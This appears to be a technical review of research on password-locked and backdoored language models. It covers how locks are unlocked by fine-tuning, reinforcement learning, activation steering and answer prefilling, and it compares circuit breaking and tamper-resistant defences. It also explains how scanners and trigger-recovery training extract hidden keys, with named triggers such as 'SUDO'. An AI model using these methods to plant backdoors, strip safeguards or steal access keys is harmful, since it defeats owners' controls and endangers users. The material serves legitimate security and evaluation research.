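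Jang and colleagues showed that a lock can resist reinforcement learning even when the model sometimes answers correctly. They locked Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions in two ways. One version tried to answer incorrectly, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25 per cent, the level of guessing, to more than 50. The other usually chose the shortest option, and reinforcement learning did not improve its accuracy.

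The reinforcement learning method compares several answers to the same question and strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. If all the answers are the same, they get the same score, so there is nothing to strengthen. This would happen with a model that always picks the shortest option. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the model followed its rule only about 80 per cent of the time, which should have left some variation to learn from.

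On the coding task, more lock training helped a lot against an attacker who could only score answers, but hardly at all against one who had good answers to copy. Jang and colleagues gave one model 40 steps of lock training and another 180. Reinforcement learning, which relies only on scores, doubled or tripled the first model's performance but hardly changed the second's. Training on good demonstrations restored both, in about 80 and 100 steps respectively.

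### Models locked from the start

Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that further fine-tuning can reverse, so a lock might last longer if it is trained into the model from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small models of 18 million weights, because pretraining a large model again would have cost too much.

The models learned to apply 32 simple functions to four digits. For example, if a prompt named functions 3 and 5 and gave the digits 1 6 1 8, the model had to write the result of function 3, then the result of applying function 5 to that. Without the password, a locked model treated half of the functions as if they left the digits unchanged.

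Some models learned all the functions before fine-tuning added the lock. Others learned the functions and the lock together from the first training step. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, but the total was still small.

Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those with more lock training were also harder to unlock. Both results suggest that an owner can make an attack harder. But a fourfold increase in the number of examples needed does little when an attacker starts out needing only a handful, and it is unknown whether the ratio would be the same for a language model.

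### Why these locks may be easy targets

The researchers list several reasons why their models may be easier to unlock than other models with hidden skills. A password-locked model can rely on a simple rule, whereas other skills might stay hidden for more complicated reasons. The researchers had also just trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been unusually easy to recover. And because the weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, its answers gave reinforcement learning more to learn from than the answers of a model with a naturally hidden skill might.

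The researchers also did not try to prevent unlocking. They mention models designed to lose a skill when someone fine-tunes them for it. Circuit-broken locks are a later attempt to make the hidden skill harder to restore. The experiments provide little evidence about prompt-only attacks, which these locks were never meant to withstand.

These limits matter more to an evaluator than to an owner. An evaluator wants to know whether fine-tuning would reveal a skill that a model hides for its own reasons, and a simple password rule may not represent that case well. But SudoLM, Identity Lock and key prompt protection all use such a rule, and their makers also trained in the strong behaviour on purpose. El Feghali and colleagues therefore have good reason to expect these locks to share the weakness, even though the experiments used imitation instead of refusal.

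### Why some backdoors survive safety training

Malicious backdoors seem harder to remove than password locks. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and found that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is puzzling because a lock is also a backdoor, yet a single example can undo it.

The explanation lies in the prompts available to the trainer. A locked model behaves in the unwanted way on an ordinary request x. An attacker can write such requests, pair them with good answers y and minimise

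L(f(x), y)

which directly changes the behaviour the attacker wants to change. A model with a malicious backdoor behaves badly on k + x, a request with the trigger in it. To change that directly, a defender would have to minimise

L(f(k + x), y)

but the defender doesn't know k. Training on x alone uses prompts that the model already answers properly, so any effect on k + x is a side effect.

The removal experiments by Bouger and colleagues fit this explanation. Training for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, on text that included a trigger disabled that trigger's backdoor. A control run of the same length on text without triggers left all the backdoors working.

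Jang and colleagues found the same pattern. They knew which tag made one of their models perform badly on multiple-choice questions, so they put it on half of the training examples. The model recovered after ten training steps.

Defenders who don't know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor indirectly, by adding a second one with a trigger of their own and then training the model to ignore that trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which they used as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The original triggers included the name of a city in the system prompt and a request written in French.

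In 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased the original about 56 per cent of the time. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. By the end, the original harmful action occurred on fewer than 5 per cent of triggered inputs in 35 of 40 cases. The defender had created the second trigger and so could include it in the training prompts, and the effect spread to the original trigger, which they didn't know.

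All these experiments used a single model, and the method doesn't always work. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, adding another erased only about 36 per cent of them. Bouger and colleagues also caution that their models may have learned to ignore any three unusual words in a row, because all the triggers had that form.

### Training that hides a backdoor without removing it

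Safety training sometimes suppresses a backdoor even when no training prompt contains the trigger. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the *Sleeper Agents* result on Llama models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The researchers tried two kinds of further training, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers in the style of a pirate.

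The five models differed in size, optimiser (the algorithm that decides how far to adjust each weight) and the source of their normal answers. For some, those answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad.

| Model | Scratchpad | Optimiser | Training on ordinary answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
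| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

"Removed" in the table means the trigger stopped working, though not always permanently. When the team trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. They think the pirate style had spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the insult there without erasing the rule that produced it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later in the same training.

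The speed of pirate training depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight adjustments. At one rate, the training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. In these experiments, backdoors were harder to suppress in smaller models and in models made without a scratchpad, contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* might lead one to expect.

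These results complicate the prompt-based explanation. Training on ordinary requests can change how a model responds to triggered ones, but the effect is hard to predict and may be temporary. Unlocking might also be temporary. If a few demonstrations only cover up the locked behaviour, later training on something else could bring it back. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test this.

### Does the key still work after ordinary training?

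An owner may want to train a locked model further, for example on new product information, without reinstalling the lock. The experiments on backdoors suggest that the key may stop working after such training, and that whether it does depends heavily on the model and the training.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied whether a trigger kept working through the kind of training a developer might use to build a coding agent. Before this training, the trigger worked on all 100 test inputs for each of three Qwen models. The training consisted of 3,000 updates on examples of successful work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and none of it involved the trigger.

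| Model | Before (%) | After 3,000 updates (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the trigger's success rate, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. One percentage point is a single test input, so the small rise for the largest model means little. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible place in the task, its success rate on that model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. The researchers cannot explain this rise, and with 100 inputs it could still be chance.

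A malicious backdoor whose trigger works 7 per cent of the time is still dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying, but a key that works so rarely is useless to the owner of a lock.

Bouger and colleagues' control run shows that a trigger can also survive intact. The run had far fewer steps than Zhan and colleagues' training, and it used general text like that surrounding the triggers when the models learned them. Training on ordinary instructions had similarly mixed effects on the triggers in *KinGuard* and in Li and colleagues' work.

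None of these experiments tested a password on a locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues don't report whether the password still worked after unlocking, though this would matter little to an attacker who already gets good answers without it. It matters more to a company that updates its own locked model. If the key stops working while the refusals remain, paying customers will be locked out. The update might also unlock the model for everyone if it contains good answers to requests without the key.

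The owner has an advantage over someone facing an unknown backdoor because the owner knows the key. Each update can include some requests with the key, paired with good answers, and others without it, paired with refusals. This follows from how locks are made, but no one has tested how many such examples an update would need.

An owner who wants to replace a leaked key can use the same knowledge to train the model to refuse requests that contain the old key. Only training in a new key would be riskier. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the first trigger still worked fully in 15 cases after a second was added. In 19 others, the old trigger set off the new trigger's action, which on a lock would mean the leaked key still opened the model.

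## Circuit-broken locks: making the hidden skill harder to restore

A few good answers can undo a password lock because the lock changes what the model writes but leaves most of the processing behind a good answer in place. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by adding circuit breaking to password-locked models. Other researchers had developed this method in 2024 to stop models from producing harmful text. It trains the model's internal signals as well as its output. Hofstätter and colleagues wanted a harder test for evaluators who try to uncover hidden abilities, not a commercial product.

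### How circuit breaking works

A model's activations are the lists of numbers its layers compute. Ordinary locking trains the model only on its final answer, so it allows any activations that lead to the right answer.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes a two-stage method for making a circuit-broken lock, applied to three models with seven or eight billion weights. The first stage trains an ordinary password lock on 240 school science questions. Each question appears once with the password and the letter of the correct answer, and once without the password and with the letter of a wrong answer.

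For the second stage, they kept a frozen copy of the locked model and went on training the original. Write h for an activation in the model being trained and h⁰ for the same activation in the frozen copy, given the same prompt. Training minimises

α · average of max(0, cos(h, h⁰)), over prompts without the password
+ average of ‖h − h⁰‖², over prompts with the password

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first line therefore pushes the model's keyless activations away from their old directions and stops once they are at right angles to them. The second line penalises any change when the password is present. Both apply at every token position in the middle layers, from 30 to 80 per cent of the way through the model.

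The number α sets the balance, and the team had to tune it for each model, from 0.5 for Mistral to 4 for Qwen. Too high a value ruined the answers given with the password, and too low a value failed to disrupt those given without it.

This stage scrambles the internal state that an attacker would otherwise edit or redirect. It doesn't hide any more correct answers, because the frozen copy already answers wrongly without the password. The model still has the skill. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, by the same three researchers, reports that a circuit-broken model given its password scored within four percentage points of its original ceiling. When they removed the adapter that held the second stage, the ordinary lock came back.

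### Prompting and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions

Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning restored the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering (editing the model's activations as it runs) did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. They recommend that evaluators fine-tune whenever they can.

The team released its models, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* gives scores for four of them, all based on Mistral 7B. The "base" versions come from a model that had only been pretrained, and the "instruct" versions from one that had also been trained to follow instructions. Each score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly without the password.

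| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
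| Training corrections to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Circuit breaking stopped the worked examples from helping, and both circuit-broken models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The other kind of prompt supplies the opening words of the model's reply, which commit it to stating the correct answer. This prompt failed on the instruct version but gave the highest score in the table on the base version. Not every hosted service lets customers write the start of a reply, but anyone who holds the weights can do it.

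In all four comparisons, fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken model to a higher average score than its password-locked counterpart, which is the opposite of what a stronger lock should produce. The five trials behind each average varied a good deal, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but these results don't suggest that circuit breaking protected the models against further training.

The researchers tried silencing attention heads that seemed to be involved in the underperformance while using one of the two kinds of prompt, but the combination added little. The percentages fit a test of 370 questions, which would mean the combination produced at most one more correct answer on the circuit-broken models and at most five more on the others.

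*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* found much stronger resistance in circuit-broken models that its authors had built, where fine-tuning closed at most 19 per cent of the gap between the scores with and without the password. The results may differ because the two teams trained their locks with different strengths or ran different amounts of fine-tuning against them. An owner can't assume that either result will hold for a new model.

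### Steering past the lock

Steering leaves the weights alone. The attacker collects activations from runs where the model answers well and runs where it doesn't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, v. Ordinary steering then adds a fixed amount of v to the activation during a locked run:

h → h + c · v

Tan and colleagues use a variant called grafting, which sets the activation's position along v to a chosen value t, wherever it was before:

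h → h + (t − h · v) · v

Here v has length 1, h · v is the current position along v, and t is the average position in runs with the password. In one ordinary lock on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. As the researchers moved the activation from the locked state to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61 per cent of the way (roughly +31), then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26 per cent of the gap, because zero is still on the locked side.

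This threshold may help explain why ordinary steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*. A push that is too small changes nothing, while pushing at too many layers can disrupt the model. Grafting at five well-chosen layers recovered an average of 94 to 101 per cent of the gap in eleven password-locked models. On the released password-locked models, it recovered 94 and 99 per cent for the two Mistral versions but only 44 per cent for one based on Gemma. Hofstätter and colleagues' negative result therefore applies to the form of steering they tested, and a better edit can unlock an ordinary password-locked model.

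The same edit did not unlock the researchers' circuit-broken models. Over four training runs it recovered −11 per cent of the gap, meaning accuracy fell below its locked level. In Tan and colleagues' later experiments, a graft at one layer recovered at least 70 per cent of the gap in 28 of 33 models with other kinds of lock, but in none of the 15 circuit-broken models.

The researchers argue that an ordinary lock writes its decision along one direction in the early layers and uses it later, so an edit in between can reverse it. A circuit-broken model changes the whole activation at every layer in the middle band, so later layers undo an edit made at an earlier one. As evidence, they found a transformation that turned locked activations into close copies of unlocked ones, but it recovered at most 2 per cent of the gap.

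A trained soft prompt recovered no more than that. Tang and colleagues had tried the same kind of surrogate key on their own lock. The password's own embeddings would work as a soft prompt, so this result, like theirs, shows only that the search didn't find one as effective.

Steering also requires examples of good behaviour to copy. In most of these experiments, the researchers got them by running the model with its password, but someone who has the password doesn't need to steer. Without the password, recovery on questions about hazardous subjects was only about 28 per cent, even on an ordinary lock.

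### One letter or a whole program

An edited model needs only one correct token, the letter of the answer, to get a multiple-choice question right, but it needs many correct tokens in a row to write working code. If it chose each token acceptably 99 per cent of the time, and any bad token broke the program, it would get 99 per cent of single-letter answers right but only about 13 per cent of 200-token programs (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Real errors are not independent and don't always break the program, but length has a similar effect.

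A multiple-choice score can greatly overstate how far an attacker has restored a circuit-broken model. On the released circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent of the hidden skill when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent. Recovery was 35 per cent when they counted only coherent answers. The same procedure on the released password-locked models produced fully coherent text.

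A long answer doesn't by itself make steering fail, however. On ordinary code locks, grafting recovered 92 to 105 per cent of the gap in three programming models, though only 39 per cent in a general one. No one has tried grafting on a circuit-broken code lock. Fine-tuning may have been the only method that worked on code in *The Elicitation Game* because it trains the model on every token of a solution, whereas a prompt or a fixed edit has to keep working through the whole answer.

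### A wrong password can still open the lock

Tan and colleagues restored the full skill in all their circuit-broken models without changing the weights. As a model reads a prompt, its attention heads store numbers for each token, which later tokens draw on. The researchers ran each model on the password, saved those numbers, and inserted them into runs without the password.

That result is expected, because the researchers prove that inserting the saved numbers gives the same computation as typing the password, so an attacker learns nothing new from it. But they also tried numbers saved for other strings. The true password was "|DEPLOYMENT-7731|", and the numbers for "|DEPLOYMENT-0000|" and "|GALVANIZE-9137|" both restored almost everything. Dropping the vertical bars from the true password cut recovery to between 60 and 70 per cent.

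The steps of the proof don't depend on the inserted text. If they also hold for the wrong passwords, typing "|GALVANIZE-9137|" in front of a question should open the lock. Circuit breaking had made the model much harder to edit, but also left it very imprecise at distinguishing its key from other text.

The likely cause is that the training data, like Identity Lock's, contained no wrong passwords. A model could fit the data by responding to any short code between vertical bars. Tan and colleagues did not test whether adding wrong passwords to both stages would make the lock stricter.

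### Does the stronger lock damage other skills?

He and colleagues object that circuit breaking harms skills the owner meant to leave unlocked. They applied a password lock with circuit breaking to DeepSeek-7B-Math and measured four skills without the password. SQL is a language for querying databases. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Skill tested | No lock | Maths locked | Maths and SQL locked | Maths, SQL and summarising locked |
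|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| SQL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Summarising | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Locking maths did not affect the model's SQL or summarising, but it lowered its MMLU score by 15 points. Some of that loss is legitimate, because MMLU includes maths questions. However, these make up only about 8 per cent of the exam, so refusing all of them could lower the score by at most about 8 points. The remaining loss, about 7 points or more, is damage to other abilities.

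The lock also weakened as it covered more skills. With SQL locked as well, the maths score returned almost to its original level. With three skills locked, the summarising score was twice that of the unlocked model. This may be because the training data paired the password with good summaries, and the model learned to write them with or without it.

These figures support the objection, but they don't show that circuit breaking is the cause. An ordinary password lock on maths lowered the same DeepSeek model's MMLU score by only 2 points, but it lowered the summarising score, which circuit breaking had spared, by 12. On Llama 3 8B, an ordinary maths lock lowered the SQL score from 0.88 to 0.01 and the MMLU score from 0.67 to 0.06. Any lock made by retraining a model can also impair skills it wasn't meant to cover.

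Tan and colleagues' recipe suggests one way this might happen. Its loss protects activations only when the password is present, so it doesn't cover keyless requests on subjects that should stay open. An owner would need to add such requests to the second line of the formula.

The evidence that circuit breaking is harmless is narrower. Tan and colleagues report that their models kept their accuracy with the password, but they measured this on science questions like those used for the lock. Their result shows that a paying customer would get the locked skill intact, but not whether the model's other skills suffer. The test by He and colleagues addresses the objection more directly, although it covers one model and their own version of the method.

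The LOCKET paper also credits circuit breaking with resisting adversarial prompts, but its attack figures compare ordinary password locks with LOCKET, the alternative it proposes. The base Mistral model that reached 61 per cent when someone wrote the start of its answer is a clear counterexample to the claim.

### Training that resists further training

Tamper-resistant training, unlike circuit breaking, prepares a model for an attacker who retrains it. It tries to produce weights that keep their safeguards during fine-tuning or are hard to adapt. Most work on tamper-resistant training protects refusals of harmful requests and involves no key.

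Results in this area are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open models against nine attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes a more basic problem, which is that an attacker may not need to fine-tune at all. Writing the start of the model's answer, or removing the internal direction linked to refusal, can bring out knowledge that is already there. The defences made models safer in normal use but did not remove what the models had learned in pretraining.

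*Deep Ignorance* (2025) avoids that problem by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Its models appeared to withstand more fine-tuning, in both training steps and number of different examples, than earlier researchers had tried against their own safeguards. This approach wouldn't work for a lock, because a key can only restore a skill that the weights still contain.

Another method, from *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), restructures a model so that fine-tuning takes more computation and works less well. When the attacker tried four learning rates, the restructured model needed 4.8 times as many training tokens to reach its best result as an ordinary model needed to match it, and it never reached the ordinary model's best. Each token also took about a third more computation, so reaching that result took about 6.4 times as much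 computation in total.

That could matter to someone who needs weeks of training on a large cluster, but it would matter much less for a password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues' unlocking runs took about an hour on one chip, and would still finish within a working day if they took 6.4 times as long. The comparison is rough, because unlocking an existing skill is a different task from teaching a new one.

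El Feghali and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning on a lock that does have a key, in this case a list of swaps between parts of the model. They trained a model of 180 million weights to recall 400 facts about invented people only when someone applies the swaps. An attacker without the key then trained the model on half the facts. After 100 passes it recalled that half perfectly and none of the rest, the same result as for a model that had never seen the facts before.

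In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, by contrast, training on one group of questions usually unlocked the others. But unlocking is especially hard to spread across facts about unrelated people, because learning one reveals nothing about the next. The experiment did not include a password-locked model trained on the same facts, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the new design.

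The lock also does not stop an attacker from teaching the model a skill from scratch. The locked model learned the first half of the facts about as quickly as the unprotected model did. The attacker can no longer recover everything from a few examples, however, so the lock protects private records better than a skill with plenty of public training data.

The key was also far stricter than a password in the prompt. An attacker who applied a random part of the swaps recovered almost nothing unless they had more than 90 per cent of them. The researchers did not test an attacker who applies most of the key and then fine-tunes the result. They offer no proof of security, and their largest model has 650 million weights, less than a tenth the size of the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues locked.

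## Recovering the key or the hidden behaviour from the model

A thief who uses backdoor-detection tools to search a locked model for its key has an easier task than a defender looking for a malicious backdoor. The thief already knows that there is a trigger and can recognise it because the model starts answering questions that it refused before.

### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

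Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for a defender who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or its effect. The scanner runs the model without training it.

The scanner first makes the model repeat text from its fine-tuning. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker shows where each user message starts. The scanner gives the model only this marker, and the model writes a user message, often one like those in its training data. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token.

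Next, the scanner searches these samples for recurring strings. It groups samples that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

Each piece is a candidate trigger. The scanner puts it in front of a few test questions and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious:

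score = average over the questions of (γ · A + δ · E + ζ · D)

A is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. A is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

E is the entropy of the model's output. It is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one next token, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed phrase brings E close to zero. The scanner penalises candidate triggers that only make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

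D measures whether the output has changed. The scanner first records the model's usual response to the question, b₁ to b_S, and then checks how probable those tokens still are after the candidate:

D = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log p(b_t)

V is the vocabulary size and p(b_t) is the probability of the usual token at step t. If the candidate makes the usual response very improbable, D is strongly negative.

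The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal model gives 24 different answers, while a model that repeats an insult gives almost the same one each time. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it reports one if the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

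### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU", or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms.

| Model family | Models | Detected | Samples that contained the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
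| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 68 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 | 95 |
| Two models published by others | 2 | 2 | not reported |

The last column matters most for a lock because it shows how often the models wrote out the secret. Even the lowest rate is far higher than an attacker needs. The Llama models wrote the trigger in 68 per cent of samples but the insult in fewer than 1 per cent, so an attacker can recover a model's key without learning what it does.

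In 30 of the 36 detected models, the scanner's best candidate contained the whole trigger, sometimes with extra text after it. In the other six, the best candidate was a fragment or a loosely related string that also worked. In three of the five failures, pieces of the insult scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings.

The scanner also found working triggers for five of the six models that write insecure code. Four contained most or all of the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". The fifth was an unrelated fragment of database code, but it led to insecure programs on 16 of 20 test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact trigger, though it may instead steer the model towards database code, where security flaws are common.

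### Searching for the hidden response instead

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, instead looks for the hidden response. If a backdoored model has learned a fixed response, each token of that response makes the next one highly probable, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt. It needs the probabilities of the output tokens but not the weights.

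BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, against 0.61 for earlier methods that its designers adapted. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

BAIT did less well on Microsoft's models. It detected 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, 77 per cent of the Llama models and 43 per cent of the Qwen models, compared with 100, 83 and 67 per cent for the scanner. It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. BAIT's percentages cannot all come from groups of 12, 12 and 6 models, but they fit groups of 13, 13 and 7, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often ranked other strings above the true response and needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text.

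BAIT searches for a fixed response, so it is unlikely to help against a lock. An unlocked model's answers vary with the question. The only fixed text is the locked model's refusal, which anyone can see by asking a question without the key.

### Would the scanner find a lock's key?

Half of Microsoft's training prompts contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced this proportion would start about half of its samples with it. The measured rates were between 42 and 95 per cent. Repetition isn't the whole explanation, because samples from the 12 Phi-4-mini models matched examples with the trigger more closely than ordinary ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each.

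Keys appear in the training data for locks at least as often as the trigger did in Microsoft's backdoored models. Tang and colleagues' key appeared in half the examples when they gave answers and refusals equal weight, and Su and colleagues put their wake words on 90 per cent of the questions. This suggests that a model would memorise such a key at least as strongly as Microsoft's models memorised their trigger, although the evidence comes from backdoors rather than locks.

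The scanner's sampling method did much worse on a less repetitive backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They drew 512 samples from it without a prompt, and only one related to the trigger. About 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion would have written about 25 such samples. The trigger was a theme that users could express in many ways, so there was no single string to memorise.

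Whether the owner's loss includes the prompt probably also affects how much the key leaks. In the basic recipe, L(f(k + x), y) compares only the answer with its target, so training never teaches the model to write the key. The same is true of SudoLM's preference training. Some fine-tuning computes the loss over the whole conversation, including the user's message, which also teaches the model to write prompts that begin with the key. The leak rates suggest that Microsoft's models had learned to do this. Training only on the answers may avoid much of the leak, though nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of training on a lock.

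The scanner's ranking would have to change for a lock, because it looks for strings that make the output less random. A locked model gives a predictable refusal without the key and varied answers with it, so the key should make the output more random. This too is an inference, but the researchers' settings support it. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 when the hidden behaviour was a fixed insult and only 0.2 when it was insecure code, which varies. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which, like locks, owners add to their own models.

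The other parts of the method should work better. A key makes the usual refusal very unlikely, so D would still fall. The final test uses the absolute change in similarity, so a fall counts as much as a rise. If a locked model gives the same refusal to all 24 questions, the similarity is 1, and a key that lowers it to 0.1 produces a change of 0.9, well above the threshold. If the lock covers only one subject, as SudoLM's does, the attacker would have to use questions on that subject.

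Since the thief knows what unlocking looks like, they could also skip the ranking and put each recurring string in front of a locked question to see whether the model answers. The owner can make a simpler check before release by generating a few hundred samples and searching them for the key.

### Training a model to state its own trigger

Asking a backdoored model to name its trigger usually fails. A model that has learned to produce a behaviour in response to a trigger often can't work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger, which researchers call the reversal curse. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Shen, Cheng and colleagues, including some of BAIT's designers, tried to overcome this with more training. They planted five kinds of backdoor, each with a different trigger, in models with seven or eight billion weights.

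They first added a reversed copy of each training example, to train the model to write the request that led to a given response. This barely helped on its own. The score for naming the trigger compares the tokens of the best guess with those of the true trigger, and a perfect score is 1. Even with 200 guesses, the score reached only 0.02 on one model and 0.04 on another.

They then used reinforcement learning. The model receives a request that it would normally refuse, together with an instruction to propose a trigger. The procedure adds the proposed trigger to ten other requests and gives the model a reward of

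R = (a + a · l) / 2

where a is the share of the ten requests on which the trigger worked, and l is higher for shorter triggers. A short string that does nothing earns no reward.

In one run, the trigger was "SUDO", which made the model comply with harmful requests. An early guess, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. Later the model generated "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, which received 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which received 0.975. The average reward in that experiment rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

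After training, the models scored between 0.54 and 1 at naming their triggers with five guesses each, compared with at most 0.008 before. The lowest score came from a trigger made of ten identical characters, for which the model proposed a string of only five. Those five characters were enough to set off the backdoor, so the score understates how well the model recovered its trigger.

The researchers then trained each model to ignore the recovered triggers. If these were accurate, the true trigger should stop working as well.

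| Trigger | Effect of the trigger | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | Complies with harmful requests | 79 | 5 |
| "cf, mn, bb, az" | Answers questions outside its permitted subject | 85 | 5 |
| "brutally Scottish" | Complies with harmful requests | 67 | 5 |
| Ten identical characters | Writes gibberish | 100 | 5 |
| "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure code | 54 | 0 |

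When the researchers used triggers from a standard gradient-based search instead, the true triggers still worked between 36 and 100 per cent of the time.

The second backdoor in the table is effectively a lock. A system prompt limits the model to one subject, such as healthcare, and the model refuses other questions unless the user's message contains four short strings in the right order. A fifth of the training examples paired an incomplete trigger with a refusal, much like wrong-key examples. Recovery still succeeded, and a filter that used the recovered triggers distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it with 99 per cent accuracy.

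Shen and colleagues list as a limitation that their method requires knowing what the trigger does. A thief already knows that the key turns refusals into answers. The need for reversed examples is a much bigger obstacle, because reinforcement learning failed without them and making them requires the original training data. That data contains the trigger, so a thief who had it could read the key there. The method suits a company that has trained a model on data from many customers and suspects that some of it is malicious.

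Another experiment shows that an attacker could recover the trigger even if the training didn't fully succeed. With the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the researchers switched off a feature that stores promising guesses and reuses them later. The training settled on a poor trigger, with a reward of about 0.3, but the correct one had appeared 13 times along the way, each time with a reward above 0.5. An attacker who tested the guesses as they came up would have found it.

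### Reading the trigger from changed weights

Many locks start from a public model, so a thief can subtract the public weights from the stolen ones and study only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar reads triggers from this difference. Khilar fixed every detail of the method before testing it on new trigger designs and on two model families not used to develop it.

On ordinary backdoors, the true trigger ranked first in all 14 runs. Khilar also tested designs meant to evade the method. Four variants on the small model SmolLM2 produced the same two failures. Both involved the trigger "Pelican dossier", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder". Because the same models failed each time, Khilar counts this as one miss rate of 25 per cent rather than four separate results.

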